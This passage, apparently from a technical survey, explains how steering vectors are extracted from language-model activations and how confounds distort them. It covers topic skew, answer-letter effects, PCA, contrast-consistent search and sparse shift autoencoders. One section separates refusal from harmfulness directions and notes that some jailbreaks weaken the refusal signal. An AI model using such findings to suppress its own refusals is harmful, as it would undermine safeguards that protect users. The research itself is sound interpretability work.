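Suppose the target's mean squared distance from the grand mean is 5 along the concept direction and 9 along the topic direction, and the other classes average 1 and 10. With r = 1, the concept direction scores 5 − 1 = 4 and the topic direction scores 9 − 10 = −1. If the method keeps only the higher-scoring direction, a displacement of 2 along the concept and 2.7 along the topic becomes 2 along the concept and 0 along the topic.

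On the skewed data, this projection recovered about 86% of the difference between grand-mean centring and the oracle. But a planted topic is a favourable case, because the other classes also vary in topic and the method therefore discards it. If the target's examples were all polite and the other classes were all equally neutral, the other classes would hardly vary in politeness, and the method would wrongly keep politeness as part of the target.

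The projection also helped on ordinary AxBench data with no planted skew. Across Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, it raised the score of the usual mean difference by 0.28 to 0.36 and the score of the grand-mean vector by 0.17 to 0.19. Part of this gain came from tuning k and r separately for each concept. With the same settings for every concept, the full method scored 0.70 on Gemma, compared with 0.84 after tuning and 0.48 for the usual mean difference. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.03. Using five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit, and performance was slightly lower with 50 than with 20.

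Grand-mean centring without the projection also beat the usual mean difference in all three models. The usual method may also capture how GPT-4o-mini's examples differ in style from the steered model's own. Grand-mean centring compares a concept with other concepts, so the writer is mostly the same on both sides and the vector contains less of this style difference.

### Successes and failures with different labels

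A 90% topic skew still leaves some examples on other topics, but in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026), the imbalance was complete. The main model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, had to decide whether one statement follows from another (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". In a test of 16,384 problems, the model almost always answered "entailment", getting 99.7% of the entailments right and none of the 4,957 contradictions.

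Yuan and Vlachos tried to fix this with a steering vector. They subtracted the mean activation on failed problems from the mean on successful ones at layer 13 of 16, and added the result while the model wrote its answer. According to their appendix, both groups consisted of 100 contradiction problems, and the successes came from prompts with worked examples. Elsewhere they describe the successes as mostly entailment problems and the failures as mostly contradictions. If the appendix is right, every success ended in the label "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment", so the vector could represent better reasoning, a preference for the word "contradiction", or both.

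When the researchers applied the vector only to contradiction problems, accuracy rose to 100%. They then applied it to 500 entailment problems, on which the unsteered model was right 99.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 40.4%, and the steered model called 298 of the 500 problems contradictions. If the vector had improved the model's reasoning, it should not have changed the correct answers to these problems.

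Two further experiments also suggested that the vector changed the model's choice of label rather than its reasoning. Steering only at the final label fixed all of the contradictions, while steering only during the written reasoning fixed none. On three other reasoning tests, the vector gave the same accuracy as adding a constant to the model's scores for the label words. Accuracy collapsed in a similar way, to 35.4%, when the researchers built vectors from failures on MNLI, a collection of more natural inference problems, and applied them to problems the model could already solve.

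The results for weaker steering are inconsistent. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixed the contradictions without making results on the entailments worse, but their table lists 100% accuracy on the source task at three lower strengths. The drop to 40.4% occurred at the strength they selected, and weaker steering may do less damage.

Changing the extraction method did not solve the problem. The researchers replaced the mean difference with the first principal component of the contrasting activations, which is the direction along which those activations vary most. Accuracy on the entailment problems still fell to 44.2%.

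Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the two groups by label, removing the label direction by projection, or swapping the labels in the prompts, but they report no results for any of them. Balancing would have been difficult with the model's ordinary answers because it requires both correct and incorrect answers with each label. The model gave no correct "contradiction" answers and got only about 30 of the 11,427 entailment problems wrong. Adding worked examples to the prompt can produce correct "contradiction" answers, but if only the successful prompts contain them, the groups also differ in whether the prompt has examples.

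### Following the letter or the meaning

In multiple-choice questions, a researcher can separate a label from its meaning by reassigning the letters. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with NormBank, a dataset that rates behaviours in context as taboo, normal or expected. The paper's pairs keep the setting and the behaviour the same but change the circumstances. For example, cooking food on a boat is taboo for an engineer and expected for a chef.

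The researchers built mean-difference vectors from prompts in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They recorded the activation just before the answer, whereas the original form of contrastive activation addition appends an answer letter. But by then the model has read the options and is about to choose a letter, and a context that makes "expected" more likely also makes C more likely. The pairs therefore differ in letter and meaning at the same time.

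They then kept each vector fixed and changed what the letters meant in the test questions. If a vector built to move answers from taboo to expected encodes the meaning, it should shift answers toward whichever letter now stands for "expected", but if it encodes the letter, it should still shift them toward C. The table gives the average effects for four models and three pairs of labels. Each figure is the change in the log-probability of the target answer minus the change for the answer it was meant to replace, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

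| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original letters, the vectors appeared to work very well. With any other assignment of letters, they moved the answer more towards the old letter than towards the intended meaning, and in two cases away from the intended meaning. When the researchers replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, the vectors still moved the answer towards the corresponding symbol, though less strongly. When the researchers changed the order of the options, the vectors' effect depended more on the symbol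 than on its place in the list.

The result depends on the model and the task. When Gao and colleagues varied the letters, the symbols and the order together, Qwen 2.5 7B followed the meaning more than the letter, while Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B followed the letter. The four models split the same way on MNLI. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions rated bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the meaning under all five new assignments.

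Layer choice may explain some of this difference. On NormBank, the meaning had a larger effect than the letter halfway through the models, but a smaller effect at the three later depths tested. For Social Chemistry, the researchers used earlier layers in three of the four models. Steering close to the output may favour the answer symbol because the later layers compute which symbol to output.

Gao and colleagues also tried two ways of removing the letter component. They first recorded the activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the question and the options. Measured as a difference in probability, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004, but the effect on the intended meaning also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007. They then returned to the usual position and removed the directions to which the model's choice of letter was most sensitive. Those directions accounted for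 15.4% of the vector's squared length and 96.3% of its letter effect. The rest of the vector had almost no effect on either the letter or the intended meaning.

Another option is to build one vector under each of the six possible assignments and average them. Each label is paired with each letter in two of the six assignments, so the letters' effects cancel in the average. Gao and colleagues tested whether these balanced vectors helped the models tell matched contexts apart, for example by rating cooking as more expected for the chef than for the engineer. The vectors instead reduced ranking accuracy by 0.25 to 0.73 percentage points compared with random vectors, depending on the answer format. This test is demanding because adding the same vector in both contexts moves both ratings in much the same way. A vector can therefore fail the test and still push all the answers towards "expected".

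Balancing the letters does not always remove the problem completely, as Tan and colleagues found when they randomised them. The imbalance formula assumes that concepts are additive, and where they are not, setting every imbalance to zero is not enough to remove it.

Multiple-choice scores can also mislead in the opposite way. When Gao and colleagues retested the Llama 2 vectors of Panickssery and colleagues, the sycophancy vector worked only in free text and the refusal vector worked only in multiple choice, as in the original results.

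### Harmfulness and refusal

The labels in these experiments were incidental to what the researchers wanted to find. Sometimes a single contrast contains two concepts that are both of interest. A common way to find a refusal direction is to subtract the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones. But a safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the requests differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model is about to refuse. If it refused 95% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones, the mean difference would be

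v = a_harm + 0.92 a_refuse

plus any other imbalances. Calling this vector "harmfulness" or "refusal" would be equally inaccurate.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examined harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. At the last token of the request, the activations grouped mainly by harmfulness. At the end of the fixed text that separates the request from the answer, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused. Mean differences at these two positions therefore gave two different directions. Adding the harmfulness direction led the models to classify harmless requests as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing that classification. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) weakened the refusal signal but left the model's representation of harmfulness largely intact.

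The lengths of the directions in the imbalance formula depend on the position at which the researcher records the activation. The choice of position can therefore matter as much as the choice of texts. For example, the same two sets of requests can give mainly a harmfulness vector at one position and mainly a refusal vector at another.

The two directions can also be separated at a single position if all four combinations are available. Let μ carry two letters, H or N for harmful or harmless requests and R or A for refused or accepted. A harmfulness vector with no refusal imbalance is

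½[(μ_HR − μ_NR) + (μ_HA − μ_NA)]

because each bracket compares requests that received the same response. Comparing harmful requests with harmful ones, and harmless with harmless, gives the refusal vector in the same way. If the two brackets point in clearly different directions, the concepts do not simply add up, and one fixed vector will not fit both cases.

It is difficult to find enough examples of the unusual combinations. Harmless requests that a model refuses often contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. A set of these requests may balance refusal but introduce an imbalance in violent vocabulary.

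Screening the prompts can help or hurt, depending on the aim. A researcher might remove the harmful requests the model accepts and the harmless ones it refuses, so that each group shows the expected behaviour. In the example above, this would raise the refusal imbalance from 0.92 to 1. The vector might then produce refusals slightly more strongly, but the researcher would have discarded the only examples that could separate refusal from harmfulness.

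Even when the pairs differ only in the target behaviour, steering with the resulting vector can change other behaviours, because a model may link them when it writes. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how mean-difference vectors affected 67 behaviours in three models. Between a third and a half of the combinations they tested had a significant side effect. Similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. Among pairs of behaviours where steering towards each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

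A side effect is therefore weak evidence that the pairs were unbalanced, and a low cosine similarity is weak evidence that a vector is safe. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusals.

### Matching the repair to the fault

The table compares the main ways to correct each kind of distortion. The sparse autoencoder entries follow from the mathematics of the method, except the one in the last row, which is based on experiments.

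| Fault | Balancing or screening examples | Projection | Amplifying SAE latents that separate the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic skew | needs examples on each topic in both groups | recovered most of the loss in the planted test | would amplify the topic |
| Answer label | needs each label in both groups, or reassigned letters | removed the letter effect but left a weak vector | would amplify the label |
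| Harmfulness mixed with refusal | needs accepted harmful and refused harmless requests | needs a separate estimate of the unwanted direction | would amplify both |
| Random variation between texts | needs only more examples | can remove variation that other classes share | gave modest gains on six concepts |

The last column refers to a method from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. It passes the activations of both groups through an SAE and gives each latent a score, the difference between its two group averages divided by the sum of its variances within the groups. It multiplies the highest-scoring latents by a factor m, between 10 and 100 in the experiments, and leaves the others unchanged. It then rebuilds the activations, adds back the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and computes the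 mean difference as usual. The new vector is

v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ Δⱼdⱼ

where the sum runs over the selected latents, Δⱼ is the difference between the group averages of latent j, and dⱼ is its decoder direction.

Scoring latents this way reduces the effect of random variation, because latents that fluctuate within the groups get low scores. But it makes an imbalance between the groups worse. Suppose one latent represents the answer label and is always on in one group and always off in the other. It has no variance within the groups, so its score is infinite, and the method would select it first and multiply its contribution by m.

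Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 prompts for each of six concepts. They counted how many more outputs showed the desired behaviour with steering than without it. For the mean difference, denoising raised this gain from 20% to 36% of prompts for political speech (eight more prompts), from 18% to 24% for sycophancy (three more) and from 28% to 30% for corrigibility (one more). They also tried many values of m and of the number of latents, so some of the improvement may come from that search. When they amplified the other latents instead, steering usually got worse, which suggests that those latents contained noise. They did not test the method on a concept that differs consistently between the groups.

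Projecting out an unwanted direction also removes the part of the target direction that lies along it, so the loss depends on the angle between the two. If both have length one and their cosine similarity is 0.6, the remaining vector has length 0.8 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the original target. If they are at right angles, nothing is lost. The directions for harmfulness and refusal, or for a label and its meaning, may well not be at right angles. In that case, projection would not recover the target direction even with a perfect estimate of the unwanted one.

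Balancing the pairs avoids this loss, but the curator has to guess which other concept varies with the target and find examples in which the two vary independently. Random pairs avoid the curator's imbalances because both texts come from the same collection, so the average shift in every concept is zero. However, concepts that occur together in the collection still tend to change together.

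## Principal components of unlabelled differences

The average difference over random pairs tends to zero, so a method for such pairs has to use how the differences vary. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which needs no labels. It subtracts the mean from a set of vectors and finds the first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. Each later component is the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

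### Representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used PCA on difference vectors to read and change high-level properties of a model, such as truthfulness. They asked about the concept in each text using a template that ends in an unfinished sentence, such as "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". They recorded the activation at the last token, paired the texts, subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and scaled each difference to length one. They call the first principal component of these vectors the reading vector. Its dot product with a new activation gives a score for the concept. Between 5 and 128 pairs were usually enough.

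They formed the pairs differently depending on the target. For concepts such as truthfulness, they paired texts at random by default. They found that a larger contrast within pairs made the results more consistent, but that random pairs were often good enough. For model behaviours such as honesty, they paired each statement with itself, once with an instruction to play an honest person and once with an instruction to play a dishonest one. For some concepts in between, such as power, they used labelled rankings to pair scenarios that differed widely in how much power someone had.

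Zou and colleagues used labels to fix the vector's sign and to choose the layer, although they describe the default procedure as unsupervised. In one test they used 25 labelled examples for both. The sign has to be fixed because v and −v are equally valid principal components, and PCA does not determine which end means "true". *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, reverses the vector if labelled negative examples score higher on it than positive ones. The template also matters because it names the concept before PCA begins. Leaving it out greatly reduced accuracy on a test of which scenario is more pleasant. Random pairing therefore removes the need to match texts, but someone still has to decide which concept to look for.

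On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave the correct answer the highest probability for 29.9% of questions. Asking the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words raised accuracy to 59.2%, while using reading vectors raised it to between 65.9% and 69.8%, depending on the texts used to build them. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reproduced the TruthfulQA results to within half a point. It also came close on most of five other question sets, but on RACE, a reading comprehension test, it got 62.7% for the largest model, compared with the 72.1% Zou and colleagues reported. Zou and colleagues had warned that a few runs do much worse than average because the sampled texts happen to vary in some superficial feature, which the first component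 then captures instead of the concept.

Directions were harder to use for steering a model than for reading concepts from it. A fixed reading vector, built from matched instructions to answer truthfully or untruthfully, raised the 13-billion-parameter model's TruthfulQA accuracy from 35.9% to 42.4%. Running each test question under both instructions and adding that question's own difference vector raised accuracy to 54.0%, but took more than three times the computation. Much of the information in the matched pairs was evidently specific to each question, and a single component could not capture it.

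### The covariance of random and matched pairs

Let z and z̃ be the activations on two texts drawn independently from the same dataset, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. This matrix records how much the activations vary in every direction: along a direction u of length one, their variance is uᵀΣu. The difference vector then has

mean: μ − μ = 0

covariance: Σ + Σ = 2Σ

When two activations are drawn independently from the same distribution, the covariance matrix of their difference is twice that of a single activation, because independent activations have no covariance with each other. The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and doubling a matrix doesn't change its eigenvectors. The principal components of random differences are therefore the same as those of the centred activations.

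Pairing at random therefore adds nothing to PCA, and a researcher could expect the same directions from running PCA on the single activations. Pairing even wastes some data, since n texts give only n/2 separate pairs. In practice the match is approximate because Zou and colleagues scale each difference to length one, which gives small differences more influence. This scaling does not change the components or their order if the activations follow a normal distribution, but it can for other distributions. The version of the method in AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, works the same way. It pools the activations from examples with and without the concept, splits them into random pairs, and scales the differences.

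In matched pairs, the two activations are not independent. If C is the covariance between partners, and either partner is equally likely to come first, the difference vector has covariance

2Σ − C − Cᵀ

The variance of the differences along a direction u is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where σ² is the variance of single activations along u and ρ is the correlation between the two activations in a pair. Curation can therefore help PCA in two ways. If both texts of a pair always have the same topic, ρ is 1 along the topic direction and the differences have no variance along it. If they always have opposite sentiment, ρ is −1 along the sentiment direction and the variance is twice that of random pairs.

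The order of the texts in each pair matters because PCA subtracts the mean of the difference vectors. If the positive text always comes first, the concept shift ends up in that mean and PCA removes it. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers the extreme case where every pair differs by the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly, whereas PCA picks the direction of greatest variance. Zou and colleagues avoid the problem for matched pairs by reversing every second difference, and *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by a random sign. Either step brings the mean close to zero and turns the shared shift into variance, which PCA can find.

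### A worked example

Suppose each activation has two entries. The first is sentiment, which is 1 or −1, and the second is topic, which is 2 or −2. All four combinations are equally common. The table gives the variance along each direction for single activations and for several ways of pairing them.

| Data | Sentiment | Topic | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single activations | 1 | 4 | topic |
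| Random pairs | 2 | 8 | topic |
| Opposite sentiment, random topic | 4 | 8 | topic |
| Opposite sentiment, same topic in 75% of pairs | 4 | 4 | undetermined |
| Opposite sentiment, same topic in 95% of pairs | 4 | 0.8 | sentiment |

In random pairs, the topic differs half the time, and each such difference is 4 or −4, so the variance is 16 × ½ = 8. When the topic differs in only 5% of pairs, the variance falls to 16 × 0.05 = 0.8. Even when the paired texts have opposite sentiment, sentiment becomes the first component here only if the topic matches in more than 75% of pairs.

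PCA can work well when the target concept is prominent, particularly in a dataset assembled around that concept. On AxBench, Xenos and colleagues found that steering with a principal component raised the score by 193% over the unsteered model. The best existing method they tested raised it by 198%, and their own contrastive projection raised it by 404%. When they required ratings of at least 1.4 out of 2 for fluency and for following the instruction, PCA's gain dropped to 96%, so some of the original gain came with a loss of quality.

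Even when a concept is prominent, PCA may not isolate it, because PCA's components are always at right angles and concept directions may not be. For example, if two unrelated concepts have equal variance and directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the first component lies halfway between the two directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to each, and the second is proportional to their difference. Steering along either component would change both concepts, and collecting more data would not help. Sparse shift autoencoders try to solve this by assuming that few concepts change in each pair.

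### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used matched but unlabelled pairs to look for a direction that represents truth. Each pair is a yes-no question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". One of the two is true, but the method, contrast-consistent search, is given no labels showing which.

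The two inputs also differ in their last word. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues centred the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately, which sets the mean difference to zero. In contrastive activation addition, the mean difference is the steering vector, but here it mostly represents the words "Yes" and "No". Centring doesn't remove the truth difference because the researchers made the "Yes" version true in half the pairs and the "No" version true in the other half. If "Yes" had been correct for 90% of the questions, a truth shift of 1 or −1 would have had a mean of 0.8, and centring would have left a variance of 0.36, compared with 1 for balanced answers.

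The next step is to train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version. Training minimises the average over all questions of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the loss has a second term, the confidence loss, which shrinks as the smaller probability approaches zero. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both options in their evaluation and reported the better accuracy.

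Averaged over ten datasets and five models, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted to balance the two options, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%. Contrast-consistent search also remained accurate when the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the prompt. For UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

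Burns and colleagues also tried the first principal component of the centred difference vectors. This method ignores the consistency requirement, and it scored 70.1%. Most of the success therefore seems to come from constructing the pairs so that truth is one of the main things that still varies.

### Distractors

Burns and colleagues argued that few features besides truth would satisfy their consistency requirement. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-no property of the questions can satisfy it. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property, such as containing the letter q, and 0 for the rest. Define a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value.

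A second theorem starts from any existing probe and replaces each probability p with 1 − p on any chosen set of questions. Pairs of probabilities that summed to one still do. With a version of the confidence loss that treats 0 and 1 alike, the total loss is also unchanged, but the probe now gives the opposite answers on the chosen questions. The right choice of questions can therefore make the probe match any property.

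The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training would find them. To see what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues ran the methods on film reviews using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The task was to tell whether a review was positive, and the two inputs of each pair ended in "positive" and "negative". The researchers then added a distractor, appending "Banana" to a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and a clustering method instead separated the Banana pairs from the Shed pairs. So did many of the contrast-consistent search probes, which differed only in their random starting values, and some separated the pairs perfectly.

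This result is surprising under the equation z = Ac, because subtraction should cancel the extra word that both inputs of a pair contain. The word's effect remains, which suggests that the model represents the word partly in combination with the label, so the difference between "positive" and "negative" depends on which word follows. Tan and colleagues' experiments with answer letters pointed to a similar interaction. A feature that two inputs share can therefore distort their difference vector, even in a carefully matched pair.

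In a more realistic version, the prompt stated a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. All the unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the review itself. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether the label at the end repeats the word she used, rather than represent her opinion.

The effect was weaker when the distractor was less explicit. In a topic classification task, the worked examples showed Alice deliberately giving wrong answers about companies, but the test question did not state her answer. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent search probes predicted she would be wrong about companies, while PCA and clustering mostly still gave the correct topic. Accuracy on TruthfulQA also varied across three natural prompts with no added distractor. Without labels, there is no principled way to choose among such prompts.

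### Variance and consistency

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains why contrast-consistent search resembles PCA. On five datasets where the full method reached 87% to 100% accuracy with Llama 2 7B, probes trained on the confidence loss alone reached 81% to 100%, and probes trained on the consistency loss alone reached only 60% to 70%. A probe can minimise the consistency loss by always outputting 0.5, but preventing this in other ways did not restore the accuracy. Schouten and Bloem show that the confidence loss also pulls the probe towards directions of high variance. Probes trained on it alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component.

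The consistency loss is not enough on its own because it is also small along any direction where the activations barely vary. All the probabilities along such a direction are close to 0.5, so each pair's two probabilities add up to about one regardless of the texts' content. Schouten and Bloem therefore propose looking for a direction along which the sum of the two partners' activations varies little compared with the activations themselves. This is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution that does not depend on random starting values.

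In the notation above, the sum of two partners has variance 2σ²(1 + ρ) and their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). PCA finds the direction in which the difference has the most variance, which can result from a large σ² or a low ρ. The relative measure depends only on ρ. In the third row of the worked example, the texts have opposite sentiment and random topics. PCA ranks topic first, but the relative measure ranks sentiment first because ρ is −1 for sentiment and 0 for topic.

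When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the answer word, PCA and the relative methods performed almost equally well on these real datasets. At the full stop after it, PCA fell to between 51% and 56% on three of the datasets, while the relative methods scored between 93% and 99%. The activations there evidently still encoded truth, but something else varied more.

Relative consistency does not remove the problem of distractors. Whether the label agrees with Alice flips between the two texts in a pair as reliably as whether the label is true, so both have a ρ of −1. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that centring removes the most prominent difference between the inputs, their wording, but does not guarantee that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. For random pairs, the relative measure cannot distinguish between directions,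 because the two texts are independent and ρ is zero in every direction.

### Different directions with similar effects

PCA and the mean difference can give very different directions from the same texts. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) tested whether this matters for steering. They used 50 curated pairs for each of five traits, including formality, sentiment and truthfulness, at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The cosine similarity between each trait's mean difference and the first principal component of its activations ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

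They then steered with each vector and used classifiers to score how strongly the outputs showed the trait. To compare the two sets of scores, they computed Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, values below 0.2 are negligible. The absolute value of d ranged from 0.005 to 0.252 and was below 0.2 in eight of the ten cases. For sentiment in Llama, where the vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, d was 0.19.

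Venkatesh and Kurapath explain this with a mathematical argument. For a small push, adding αv to an activation changes the model's output logits by approximately αJv, where the matrix J contains the rate at which each logit responds to each entry of the activation. Suppose there is a vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. Such vectors make up the null space of J. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output. For example, if the output depended only on the sum of two entries, adding (1, 0) and adding (−1, 2) would have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is −0.45. In such a case, nobody could tell from the model's behaviour which vector is the direction of the concept.

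The argument is sound for one prompt, but J changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to lie in its null space every time. These models also have many more logits than activation entries, so J may have no exact null space, only directions with very weak effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that most directions are inert, but they base this on how activations vary over 200 prompts. In any model, activations on 200 prompts can't vary in more than 200 directions. A direction in which activations rarely vary may still affect the output, and they acknowledge that they did not check this.

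Weak steering could also explain the small values of d. If neither vector changed the trait much, the two sets of scores would be similar whatever the vectors' directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that the vectors reliably shift behaviour, but their tables do not compare steered with unsteered scores. They report that the mean-difference vectors moved the full set of logits by a distance of 44 to 206. Spread evenly over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, that is less than 0.7 per token, though a few relevant tokens may have changed much more.

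In another test, they added random vectors of length one at right angles to the steering vector, and the average d was only 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. But if a steering vector has length 5, this addition turns it by only 11 degrees, so the output should hardly change even if every direction matters.

When Venkatesh and Kurapath made the random vectors as long as the steering vector, the logits moved 54% to 105% as far as they had under steering. Directions at right angles to the steering vector therefore also affect the logits considerably. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding the random vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the steering vector with another random vector of the same length. However, replacing a vector with one at right angles to it moves the activation √2 times as far as adding one, so we would expect a ratio of 1/√2, or about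 0.71, if all directions mattered equally. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, which fits the fact that its steering vectors moved the logits more than random vectors did.

The results for the two extraction methods are also hard to explain if directions at right angles to the mean difference have no effect. In that case, a principal component of the same length with a cosine similarity of −0.54 to the mean difference would steer about half as strongly, and the opposite way. For the two vectors to work equally well, the part at right angles must contribute much of the steering effect. The minus sign may mean little, because a principal component can point either way and the paper does not describe how the sign was chosen.

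Testing the random perturbations on different kinds of prompts also produced evidence against equivalence. On the original kind, d rose to about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but d is divided by the spread of the scores, so more noise should have lowered it.

Braun and colleagues provide better evidence for the broader claim. Their prompt formats produced very different vectors with similar average effects. They measured those effects against the unsteered model, so weak steering cannot explain the similarity. A successful steering test therefore does not show that a vector is the direction of a concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that identifying that direction requires further assumptions about the structure of the activations. They suggest sparsity as one such assumption but did not test it.

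## Sparse shift autoencoders and their guarantee

Unlike PCA, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) of Joshi and colleagues can separate concepts whose directions are not at right angles. It learns directions that reconstruct every difference vector, using as few of them per pair as possible. They prove that, under four assumptions about the model and the pairs, these are the true concept directions, even without labels. Random pairs of ordinary texts are likely to break at least one of those assumptions, so the theorem does not support their claim that researchers can make suitable pairs by sampling any two prompts from a dataset.

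### The method

Let x = z̃ − z be the difference vector of a pair and s = c̃ − c its concept shift, so that x = As. An SSAE estimates the concept shift from the difference vector, then rebuilds the difference vector from the estimate:

ŝ = W(x − b) + e,  x̂ = Dŝ + b

These equations are almost the same as those of an ordinary SAE, but they use difference vectors instead of activations and have no function σ to set latents to zero. The encoder and decoder are both affine, which means they only multiply by a matrix and add constants. The latents can be negative because a concept can decrease as well as increase between the two texts.

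Training looks for the W, D, b and e that

minimise the average of ‖x − x̂‖²

subject to: average of ‖ŝ‖₀ ≤ β

Here ‖ŝ‖₀ is the number of nonzero latents, and β is the maximum average number of concept changes the autoencoder may use per pair. Because the limit applies to the average, a pair that differs in five concepts can use five latents if other pairs use fewer.

The number of nonzero latents is hard to optimise because it stays the same when a latent shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 and drops only when the latent reaches zero. Joshi and colleagues therefore limit ‖ŝ‖₁, the sum of the latents' absolute values, which falls steadily as the latents shrink. Training could meet this limit without making the latents sparser, because halving every latent and doubling every column of D halves the sum without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, they rescale each column of D to length one after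 every training step. They prefer a hard limit to the penalty that many SAEs use because the limit, β, has a direct meaning, whereas a small change in a penalty weight can change the solution a lot.

The correct β for real text is unknown, so Joshi and colleagues trained the autoencoder from several random starting points at each setting, compared the latents of each pair of runs using the MCC, and preferred settings where the runs agreed. Disagreement means that at least one run is wrong, but runs can also agree on a wrong answer if they settle on the same mixture of concepts.

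After training, each column of D is a candidate steering vector. If the method has worked, adding column k to an activation changes one concept by a fixed amount and leaves the others unchanged. Training alone does not show which concept that is or whether the column increases or decreases it, so the researcher has to steer with each column and read the output, or compare the latents with labelled examples.

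### From images to language models

The idea of learning from changes comes from research on recovering factors, such as an object's position and colour, from the pixels of an image. An earlier proof had shown that this is impossible from unrelated single images without further assumptions. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proved that pairs of images that differ in only a few factors determine each factor separately, even if nobody labels which factors changed. Two video frames of a robot arm taken moments apart are an example of such a pair.

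Their theorem makes the strong assumptions that the factors are continuous and independent of each other, and that the same known number of them changes in every pair. In practice, the researchers estimated this number for each pair by counting a factor as changed if its change exceeded the midpoint between the largest and smallest changes.

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, dropped the requirement of independence. In their main example, an agent moves balls with the same set of unknown pushes in every scene. If each push changes only one coordinate of one ball, and the pushes cover all the coordinates, the method recovers every coordinate up to order, scale and a constant. Pushes that change several coordinates at once generally identify only groups of coordinates. But if those groups overlap, as when some pushes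 move coordinates 1 and 2 and others move coordinates 2 and 3, the method can isolate the shared coordinate.

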